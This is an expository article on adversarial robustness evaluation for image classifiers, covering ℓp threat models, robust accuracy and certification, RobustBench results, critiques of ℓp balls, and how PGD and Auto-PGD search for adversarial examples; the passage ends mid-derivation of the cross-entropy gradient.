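# Adversarial robustness beyond ℓp norms: how optimisation measures it and where the measurements go wrong

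## What a robustness evaluation computes

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause an error. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network can classify ordinary photographs very accurately and still misclassify copies with pixel changes that a person hardly notices. An altered input that makes the classifier err is called an adversarial example.

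Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons for measuring this weakness in their guide to evaluation methods, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*: defending against real attackers, comparing systems with human abilities, and finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. All three purposes call for the worst case, which an evaluator cannot find by averaging over random noise. A robustness evaluation is therefore an optimisation problem, solved exactly or approximately for each test image.

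### Images, distances and threat models

A classifier takes an image as a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. The classifier computes a score f(x, i) for every class i and predicts the class with the highest score. The image's true class is y.

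An attacker with no restrictions could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Evaluators therefore need a threat model to limit the attacker. In computer security, the term covers an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Most of the evaluations discussed here fix the goal and the knowledge by counting any wrong class as success and assuming that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. From here on, "threat model" therefore refers only to which changes to the input an evaluation allows. These are usually defined by a distance d(x, x′) between the original image x and the altered image x′, and a budget ε, the largest distance allowed, which is difficult to choose.

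The usual distances are ℓp norms of the perturbation δ = x′ − x:

- ℓ1 sums the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

A perturbation that raises one pixel value by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4 has ℓ1 norm 0.7, ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.4. The points within distance ε of x form a ball, which under ℓ∞ is a cube. A common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

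### Two optimisation problems

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write down the two problems that evaluators solve. In the fixed-budget problem the size of the change is limited and the damage is as large as possible:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse for the true class. The last condition keeps x′ a valid image.

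The minimum-radius problem requires an error and makes the change as small as possible:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to max over i ≠ y of f(x′, i) ≥ f(x′, y) and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The problem is to find the nearest valid image on which some wrong class scores at least as high as the true one, so a tie counts as an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats both problems as ways of settling a single trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the error confident.

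In the fixed-budget problem, the evaluator wants to know whether the prediction is wrong, but this yes-or-no quantity has no useful gradient, so attacks maximise a smoother loss instead. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. In the ten-class version of their construction, the budget allows two altered images. On image A, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. On image B, it gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only image B is an adversarial example, but the cross-entropy is about 2.21 on image A and 0.71 on image B, so the maximiser picks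 image A and the attack fails.

The margin loss avoids this problem. It is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, max over i ≠ y of f(x′, i) − f(x′, y), and it is zero or positive exactly when the classifier errs (again counting ties as errors). An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the maximum of this loss over the allowed images is zero or positive. Below, an "exact solution" of the fixed-budget problem means an exact maximum of the margin loss.

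### Robust accuracy and the robustness radius

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The robustness radius r(x) of a single input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, which is the optimal value of the minimum-radius problem. If the classifier gets x itself wrong, the radius is 0.

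A simple identity connects them, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build their evaluation method on it:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with r(x) > ε.

If an image's radius is at most ε, the nearest wrongly classified image lies within the budget, so the original image does not count towards robust accuracy. If its radius exceeds ε, no wrongly classified image lies within the budget, so it counts. The convention about ties makes the inequality exact. Without it, the classifier could be correct at distance r(x) and wrong only just beyond, so the case r(x) = ε would need separate treatment.

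If five test images have ℓ∞ radii of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, the robust accuracy at ε = 0 is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy, because the classifier gets one unaltered image wrong. At ε = 0.02 it is 60%, at 0.03 it is 40%, at 0.05 it is 20%, and from 0.06 onwards it is zero. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives what *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls a robustness curve and proposes as a fuller description than the value at one budget. Cinà and colleagues call it a security evaluation curve, and some papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy.

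Exact solutions of the two problems thus carry the same information, provided that the evaluator solves the fixed-budget problem at every budget. Solving the minimum-radius problem once per image yields all the radii, and sorting them gives the whole curve. Solving the fixed-budget problem once per image gives only a yes or no for each image at one ε. But the evaluator can approximate r(x) by binary search, solving the fixed-budget problem repeatedly and halving the interval of possible radii each time, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

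### A classifier with two pixels

Both problems can be solved by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier computes s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant. It predicts the true class when s is positive. Suppose also that s(x) = 0.5 for this image, and ignore for now the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1.

A perturbation δ changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and it causes an error once it lowers the score by 0.5. Hölder's inequality limits the change in score to at most the norm of δ times the dual norm of the weights (3, 4). The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own. Under ℓ1, for instance, |3δ₁ + 4δ₂| is at most 4(|δ₁| + |δ₂|), because neither weight exceeds 4. The radius is therefore at least 0.5 divided by the dual norm of the weights. *How to compare adversarial robustness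 of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that some perturbation always reaches this bound, so the radius equals it.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Radius | A smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm: 4 | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 | (0, −0.125) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 | (−0.06, −0.08) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.5 / 7 ≈ 0.071 | (−0.071, −0.071) |

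Under ℓ1, the smallest successful attack changes only the pixel with the larger weight. Under ℓ2 it changes both pixels in proportion to their weights, and under ℓ∞ it changes both by the same amount. The fixed-budget problem gives matching answers. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08, the score can fall by 7 × 0.08 = 0.56, to −0.06, so the classifier gets the input wrong. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.08, the score can fall by only 0.4, to 0.1, so the prediction doesn't change.

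Pixel limits can enlarge a radius. If x₂ were only 0.05, the ℓ1 attack could not lower it by 0.125. It would have to lower x₂ to 0, which removes 0.2 from the score, and then lower x₁ by 0.1 to remove the remaining 0.3, assuming x₁ is at least 0.1. The ℓ1 radius would then be 0.15.

The ℓ∞ row also shows why very small changes can matter in large images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, makes this point for linear scores in general. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of only 0.01, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can still shift the score by about 0.96, because the small contributions add up.

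### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss has many local maxima, and a gradient-based search, called an attack, may stop at any of them. Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the distance and running the classifier. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the search may have missed one.

Even on the two-pixel classifier, an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08, an attack that changes only the second pixel lowers the score by at most 0.32, to 0.18, so it finds no error. An evaluator who ran only this attack would count the input as robust, although lowering both pixels by 0.08 causes a misclassification.

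Such mistakes all make a model look more robust than it is. The distance to an adversarial example that an attack has found is an upper bound on the robustness radius, since a nearer one may exist. Likewise, the share of inputs that survive an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Better attacks can only lower these figures. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) lists the robust accuracy claimed for published CIFAR-10 models beside the best evaluations then available. One model had fallen from 62.5% to 59.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and another from 67.9% to 66.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These corrections are modest, and the models were fairly robust. Carlini and colleagues describe a worse record for defences in general, with most proposals failing soon after publication. Scionis and colleagues point out that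 the standard benchmark procedure still cannot show whether a high figure comes from a strong model or a weak attack.

### Certification

Certification gives a lower bound on the radius by proving that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction. One method uses a limit on how fast scores can change. Suppose the true class leads class i by a margin m, and this lead can shrink by at most K per unit of distance. If m > Kε, the true class still scores higher than class i everywhere within the budget ε, and if this holds for every wrong class, the input is robust. For the two-pixel classifier under ℓ∞, m is 0.5 and K is 7, so the certified radius is m/K ≈ 0.071, which matches the true radius. In a deep network the known values of K are often much too large, as Zhao notes, so the certified radius may be far smaller than the true one.

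Exact methods exist for some networks, including the many that consist of linear steps and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Tjeng and colleagues use a variable that is either 0 or 1 for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative under the allowed perturbations, and encode the rest of the network as linear constraints. Given enough time, a mixed-integer solver then finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For one classifier of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and proved that the others had none, so its robust accuracy at that budget was exactly 95.62%. The method handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but if the solver runs out of time on an image, it remains unknown whether that image has an adversarial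 example. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) still warns that such programs can take a great deal of computation.

Where exact solutions are out of reach, the two kinds of bound enclose the true value:

share of inputs with a certificate ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of inputs that survive all attacks.

The gap between measured and certified accuracy may come from loose certificates, weak attacks or both. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examined models with certificates and corrected several faults in a standard attack. The corrections changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and, for one CIFAR-10 model, brought it within 0.46 points of the certified bound, so faults in the attack had caused part of the gap. Even a perfect certificate covers only the images tested, not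 the next image the classifier receives.

### Adversarial training

The fixed-budget problem also serves to make models more robust. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of L(x′, y) over allowed x′.

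In practice, adversarial training perturbs each image to raise the current model's loss, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates gradient steps with projections onto the allowed set. It then updates the model's parameters θ on the perturbed images. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls. An adversarially trained model therefore needs the same evaluation as any other, preferably with attacks that were not used in training.

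## Why most evaluations use ℓp balls, and what these leave out

Researchers have used ℓp balls since the earliest papers on adversarial examples in deep networks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for misclassified images at a small Euclidean distance from the original, as in the minimum-radius problem under ℓ2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy soon turned to the ℓ∞ norm, and in 2017 Madry and colleagues trained networks against PGD attacks in an ℓ∞ ball. Other researchers counted the changed pixels, a measure called ℓ0 although it is not strictly a norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter review this early work in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) and point out that many of the defences assume that two images closer than some ℓp threshold belong to the same class.

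*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021) reports that researchers then routinely tested new ℓ∞ attacks on Madry's networks and those of one other group, so often that some attacks may have overfitted to them. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) calls ℓp norms the "de facto standard" in academia.

### Reasons for the standard

Computing an ℓp distance takes one pass over the pixels and requires no knowledge of what the picture shows. Projection also takes little computation. For ℓ∞, the attack clips each pixel change to at most ε, and for ℓ2 it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement for ℓp norms in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, but still call the norms a natural starting point for these reasons. The ball's simple shape also helps with certification,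 as in the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers.

A fixed norm and budget make results comparable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If researchers claim robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.4 refutes the claim. A perturbation that is small only under ℓ∞ may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

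The small ball also solves a labelling problem. An evaluator has labels for the original photographs but not for the altered copies an attack produces, so each copy has to take its original's label. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) used this need to argue for ℓ∞. He compared pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair under ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9 that differed in 91 of their 784 pixels. The distance between them was 19.9 under ℓ1, 3.21 under ℓ2 and 0.996 under ℓ∞.

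Suppose every pixel of that 7 is shifted by 0.2, which leaves a readable 7 on a murky background. The shifted 7 is 784 × 0.2 = 156.8 from the original in ℓ1 and 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 in ℓ2, so any ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball around the original that contains it also contains the 9. In ℓ∞ the shifted 7 is at distance 0.2 and the 9 at 0.996, so a ball can contain the shifted 7 and exclude the 9. Goodfellow adds that this kind of noise is an unfavourable case for the other norms, and that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

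### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, turned these habits into fixed rules. Croce and colleagues set the budgets at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. They took these values from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Separate rankings use average accuracy to score models on common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

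The organisers run AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, on every submitted model. They exclude classifiers that make random choices, solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, or have gradients that are generally zero. These designs often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and no standard evaluation works reliably on them. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking.

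AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model on the leaderboard, so a second column lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Carlini's *Initial Query* includes a 2024 copy of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table in a test question for language models. The two columns agree to within a tenth of a point for most entries but differ sharply for a few. One network with a "neural ODE" component kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but perturbations computed on the published model it was built from reduced this to 64.20%.

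### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on the four ℓp rankings in July 2026 and compared their accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinary models.

| Ranking | Models | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
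| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

Models that are robust inside the ball thus make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The accuracy gaps are less certain than they look, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources and had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 matched models. With exact matches only, the mean gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

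The extreme case is a small CIFAR-10 network with a certificate. At the 8/255 budget, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison.

The newest of the 186 models dates from 2024. The project's code last changed on 31 March 2025, according to a check five months later by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the best known robust accuracy of Madry's 2018 entry is 44.04%. A model from 2020 reached 65.87%, and the leader, from 2024, reached 73.71%. Progress up to 2024 looks more like a marked slowdown than the plateau Muthukumar and colleagues describe.

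Which model leads depends on which accuracy figure is used. Bunzel finds that versions of MeanSparse, a method that modifies the internal features of an already trained network, lead all four rankings by AutoAttack accuracy. The project's own list of downloadable models, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page copied in about August 2025, has a different model first in each ranking. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the MeanSparse model has 75.28% in Bunzel's data but 73.10% in the project's list, just behind the leader's 73.71%. On the other three rankings, MeanSparse's figure is 2.5 to 3.2 points lower in the project's list than in Bunzel's data. The project's list appears to give the best known accuracy, since it also shows the neural-ODE network at 64.20%. If so, attacks stronger than AutoAttack have already changed the leader in all four rankings.

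### Closeness in pixels and closeness to the eye

An ℓp ball around an image is meant to contain images that look the same to a person. Sharif and colleagues argue that closeness in ℓp is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, because some similar-looking images are far apart in ℓp and some close images look different.

Small rotations and shifts show that two images can look alike without being close in ℓp distance. In two examples with CIFAR-sized images, an animal turned or moved slightly is still plainly the same animal, but nearly every pixel value has changed. The ℓ2 distances are at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distances at least 0.87, roughly 30 times the RobustBench budgets. Both altered images fooled a network, but an attack confined to the usual ball could not have found them.

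To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to sort images into ten categories. For each norm, one group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to look like the originals, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the network. A team member made the third group's ℓ0 images by editing digits by hand. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, an algorithm steered the attack towards low scores on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

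| Distance from the original | Unaltered images | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the clearest, because a few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another and the participants were confident in their wrong answers. The CIFAR-10 results need more care because the distances are far larger than those on the leaderboard. The ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's budget of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times its budget of 8/255. At that ℓ∞ distance, even the images meant to look harmless lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. The experiment therefore shows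 that a norm alone does not guarantee similarity, but it does not show that people misread images inside RobustBench's balls.

However, shrinking the budget does not address the other half of the objection, because a smaller ball excludes even more of the harmless changes that a classifier should withstand. A ball large enough to include a slight rotation would also include many other changes.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

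Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip and four changes to it, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth change produces an image of another class. A classifier that assigns the label "rose hip" throughout an ℓ∞ ball of that radius misclassifies the fourth image.

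Robust accuracy requires a model to give every allowed x′ the original image's label, even if the perturbation has changed the true label. It would be more natural to require the true label of x′, which is equivalent only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball. For this reason, Muthukumar and colleagues call robust accuracy a measure of stability, not correctness, and argue that a perfect score under an ℓp threat model may be neither achievable nor desirable. Their alternative, projected displacement, rates a perturbation by how far it moves an image towards examples of other classes.

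Suppose people would label every image exactly as the two-pixel classifier from the previous section does, so that the classifier is never wrong. Lowering both pixels of the example image by 0.08 then changes its correct label. An evaluation with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 still requires the old label, so it marks this classifier as not robust on the image but passes a useless classifier that gives every image the old label.

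Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be too invariant, keeping its answer even when a perturbation inside the ℓp ball changes the true label. Adversarial training can encourage this fault because it rewards the original label on every perturbed image. Sharif and colleagues warn that training with a badly chosen ball may teach a network to classify images differently from people.

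How much this matters for published rankings depends on the budget, ε. The rose-hip perturbations are 60 times larger than the ImageNet limit of 4/255, so they do not show that any label changes within that limit. For budgets as small as RobustBench's, the objection is mainly a reason not to keep raising ε to make the test harder. Eventually the perturbations could change the correct label, and the test would score models against the wrong one.

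### Attackers who are not confined to a ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raise a different complaint, from computer security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they ask which real attackers would be restricted to such a ball. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to establish the use of the ℓ∞ norm in his earlier work.

The usual argument for tiny perturbations is that people must not notice them. Sharif and colleagues give the example of an airport guard, who can stop someone wearing an obvious disguise whatever the face-recognition system outputs. This argument holds where a person is watching and would recognise the trick, but it fails for malicious software, a case that Carlini and colleagues discuss. The altered program must still do its harm and escape detection, but it need not resemble the original byte for byte. Someone trying to get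 a banned picture past a filter may also accept visible changes, as long as viewers can still make out the picture.

ℓp balls also describe physical attacks poorly. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects among attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically. A sticker changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, which puts it outside a small ℓ∞ ball. The ball allows slight changes to every pixel, but the person applying the sticker usually has no way to make them.

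Outside image classification, the link with perception disappears. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* notes that an ℓp limit may be an arbitrary restriction on the attacker for data such as network traffic. Its experiments add limits based on the feature values observed for each class, such as typical packet rates, so that altered traffic still behaves like traffic of that class.

These examples are evidence against using robust accuracy to predict security. They have little bearing on two other purposes of evaluation, finding rare failures and comparing machines with people. Those purposes require a test that a competent classifier should pass, whether or not a real attacker would try it.

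### The ball as a minimal test

Defenders of ℓp evaluation accept most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" and say it does not perfectly match real threats. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. They defend the ball as a minimal test because an attacker with realistic freedom can usually do at least as much as one confined to a tiny ball, so a model that fails against the confined attacker will almost certainly fail against the freer one.

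Part of this argument is simple logic. Let B be the ball and S a larger set of allowed changes that contains all of B. Any adversarial example in B is also in S, and therefore

robust accuracy under S ≤ robust accuracy under B.

A low score in the ball thus rules out a high score in the larger threat model, even if nobody can write down S precisely. The failure is also hard to excuse, because nobody disputes the true label when the budget is small enough. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none robustly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That is a serious fault in a system meant to recognise animals and vehicles, even if ℓ∞ is a poor model of human vision.

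The inequality applies only when S contains B, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can rotate a picture or place a sticker but cannot adjust individual pixels. For that attacker, inferring failure in practice from failure in the ball is an empirical judgement, which is presumably why Carlini and colleagues write "almost certainly".

The argument also supports rejecting models more than ranking them. Suppose model A has 70% robust accuracy in the ball and model B has 60%. Under a larger set of changes, A might keep 20% and B 50%, which the inequality allows. A two-point gain on the leaderboard is evidence of progress on the ℓp problem, but it is evidence about a different threat model only if someone has tested the connection. The minimal-test argument does not justify ever larger budgets either, because the label becomes less certain as the ball grows.

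RobustBench gives further reasons for studying ℓp robustness, which has been useful for transfer learning (adapting a network trained for one task to another), making networks easier to interpret, and stabilising the training of image generators. These are good reasons to train with ℓp perturbations, but they do not make robust accuracy a better measure of safety.

A short demonstration in the project's own instructions shows how much the models' order can change. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog, the ordinary model, which has zero robust accuracy in the ball, classified 74.4% correctly. Three models with ℓ∞ training, all of which had passed the minimal test, classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. Fog is a natural corruption, not a worst-case attack, and adversarial training does help on average across all the corruption types in the same dataset.

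## How the standard attacks search inside an ℓp ball

Most attacks on image classifiers build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which adversarial training also uses. Although the name comes from minimisation, the attack searches for an approximate solution to the fixed-budget problem by increasing the loss.

### Projected gradient descent

Let S be the allowed set, which contains every valid image within distance ε of the original image x. PGD then works as follows:

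1. Start at x or at a random point of S.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of the current image.
3. Take a step of size η in a direction s(g), which gives a proposed point u = x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η s(g).
4. Project u onto S, so that x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ is the point of S nearest to u.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

The direction s(g) is the step of length 1 in the chosen norm that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. For ℓ∞ it is sign(g), which moves every pixel value by the same amount, and for ℓ2 it is g/‖g‖₂.

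On the two-pixel classifier from the first section, raising the loss means lowering the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, so the ℓ∞ step direction is (−1, −1). With ε = 0.08 and a step size of 0.02, each step lowers the score by 0.14. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.08 after three steps and to −0.06 after four, at which point the classifier mislabels the input. A fifth step would change each pixel by a total of −0.10, and the projection would return that change to −0.08. PGD reaches the exact maximum on a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and the search can end at a local maximum.

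The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single ℓ∞ step. It needs little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later work showed that it underestimates how vulnerable models are in the worst case.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around an image to test how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at similar loss values, so they argued that a model that withstands PGD should withstand every attack that relies only on gradients. But many runs of one algorithm on one loss can end at similar values and still miss the same adversarial examples, and later attacks found some that PGD had missed.

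### Projections and the pixel limits

Under ℓ∞ the projection is exact and simple, because the ball and the pixel limits both restrict each pixel value separately. The projected value zᵢ is uᵢ clipped to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε).

For the ℓ2 ball alone, the projection shortens the perturbation if it is too long:

z = x + (u − x) · min(1, ε / ‖u − x‖₂).

The pixel limits complicate the projection. For a two-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.5) with a budget of 0.2, a proposed step of (0.3, 0.2) would take the first pixel to 1.2, which is not a valid value. The step's ℓ2 length of 0.36 also exceeds the budget. An attack could clip to the pixel limits and then project onto the ball, do the two in the opposite order, or project exactly onto the set of points that satisfy both conditions. The table gives the resulting change to the image in each case, for ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of 0.2.

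| Method | Change under ℓ2 | Change under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip to the pixel limits, then project onto the ball | (0.089, 0.179) | (0.05, 0.15) |
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (0.1, 0.111) | (0.1, 0.05) |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.173) | (0.1, 0.1) |

All six results are allowed, but only the exact projections are nearest to the proposed point. Projecting first and clipping afterwards also leaves about a quarter of the budget unused in both columns. For ℓ2, Liang and colleagues describe clipping first as a way to at least find an allowed point. The exact ℓ2 projection takes slightly more work, because the attack must find a common factor that shrinks the whole proposed step so that its length after clipping is 0.2. Here the factor is 0.866, which shrinks (0.3, 0.2) to (0.26, 0.173), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.173).

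The problem is most serious for ℓ1, because its budgets are much larger. A common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped, which kept the attack away from part of the allowed set. They derived the exact projection. Let vᵢ be the size of the proposed change to pixel value i, and let γᵢ be the room left before that value reaches 0 or 1. The exact projection changes the value, in the proposed direction, by

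max(0, min(vᵢ − λ, γᵢ)).

If the clipped changes already fit the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the changes add up to ε. In the example λ is 0.1, so the first pixel would move by 0.2 but can move by only 0.1, and the second moves by 0.1. Sorting the pixel values is enough to find λ, so the exact projection takes about as long as the projection onto the ball alone. It strengthened almost every version of PGD that Croce and Hein tried on two CIFAR-10 models.

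The pixel limits also change the steepest ℓ1 step. Without them, it would use the whole budget ε on the single pixel value with the largest gradient, but a value that ranges from 0 to 1 can't change by ε = 12. The steepest step within the limits instead changes the values in order of gradient size, each as far as it can go, until the budget runs out. For images with random pixel values and realistic budgets, Croce and Hein calculate that this step changes more than 2ε values on average, which for ε = 12 is over 24 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing so few values at a time would still make slow progress, so their attack starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step and changes fewer later. A stronger variant runs the first 60% of its iterations in balls of radius 3ε and 2ε before moving to the ball of radius ε.

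### Choosing the step size

Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size, which the evaluator has to pick. Large steps cross the ball quickly but overshoot good points, and small ones may never leave the neighbourhood of the start. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced this choice with a rule. Their Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search has a long period of exploration before it starts to refine. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

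- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After each halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the newly proposed move with 25% of the previous one. The evaluator sets only the number of iterations.

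Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, which are not robust but have gradients that are useless to an attack. On those models, the largest fixed step size worked best.

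### Choosing the loss

The loss turned out to matter more than the step size. Write zᵢ for the score f(x′, i) of class i and pᵢ for the probability that the classifier derives from the scores. The gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ.

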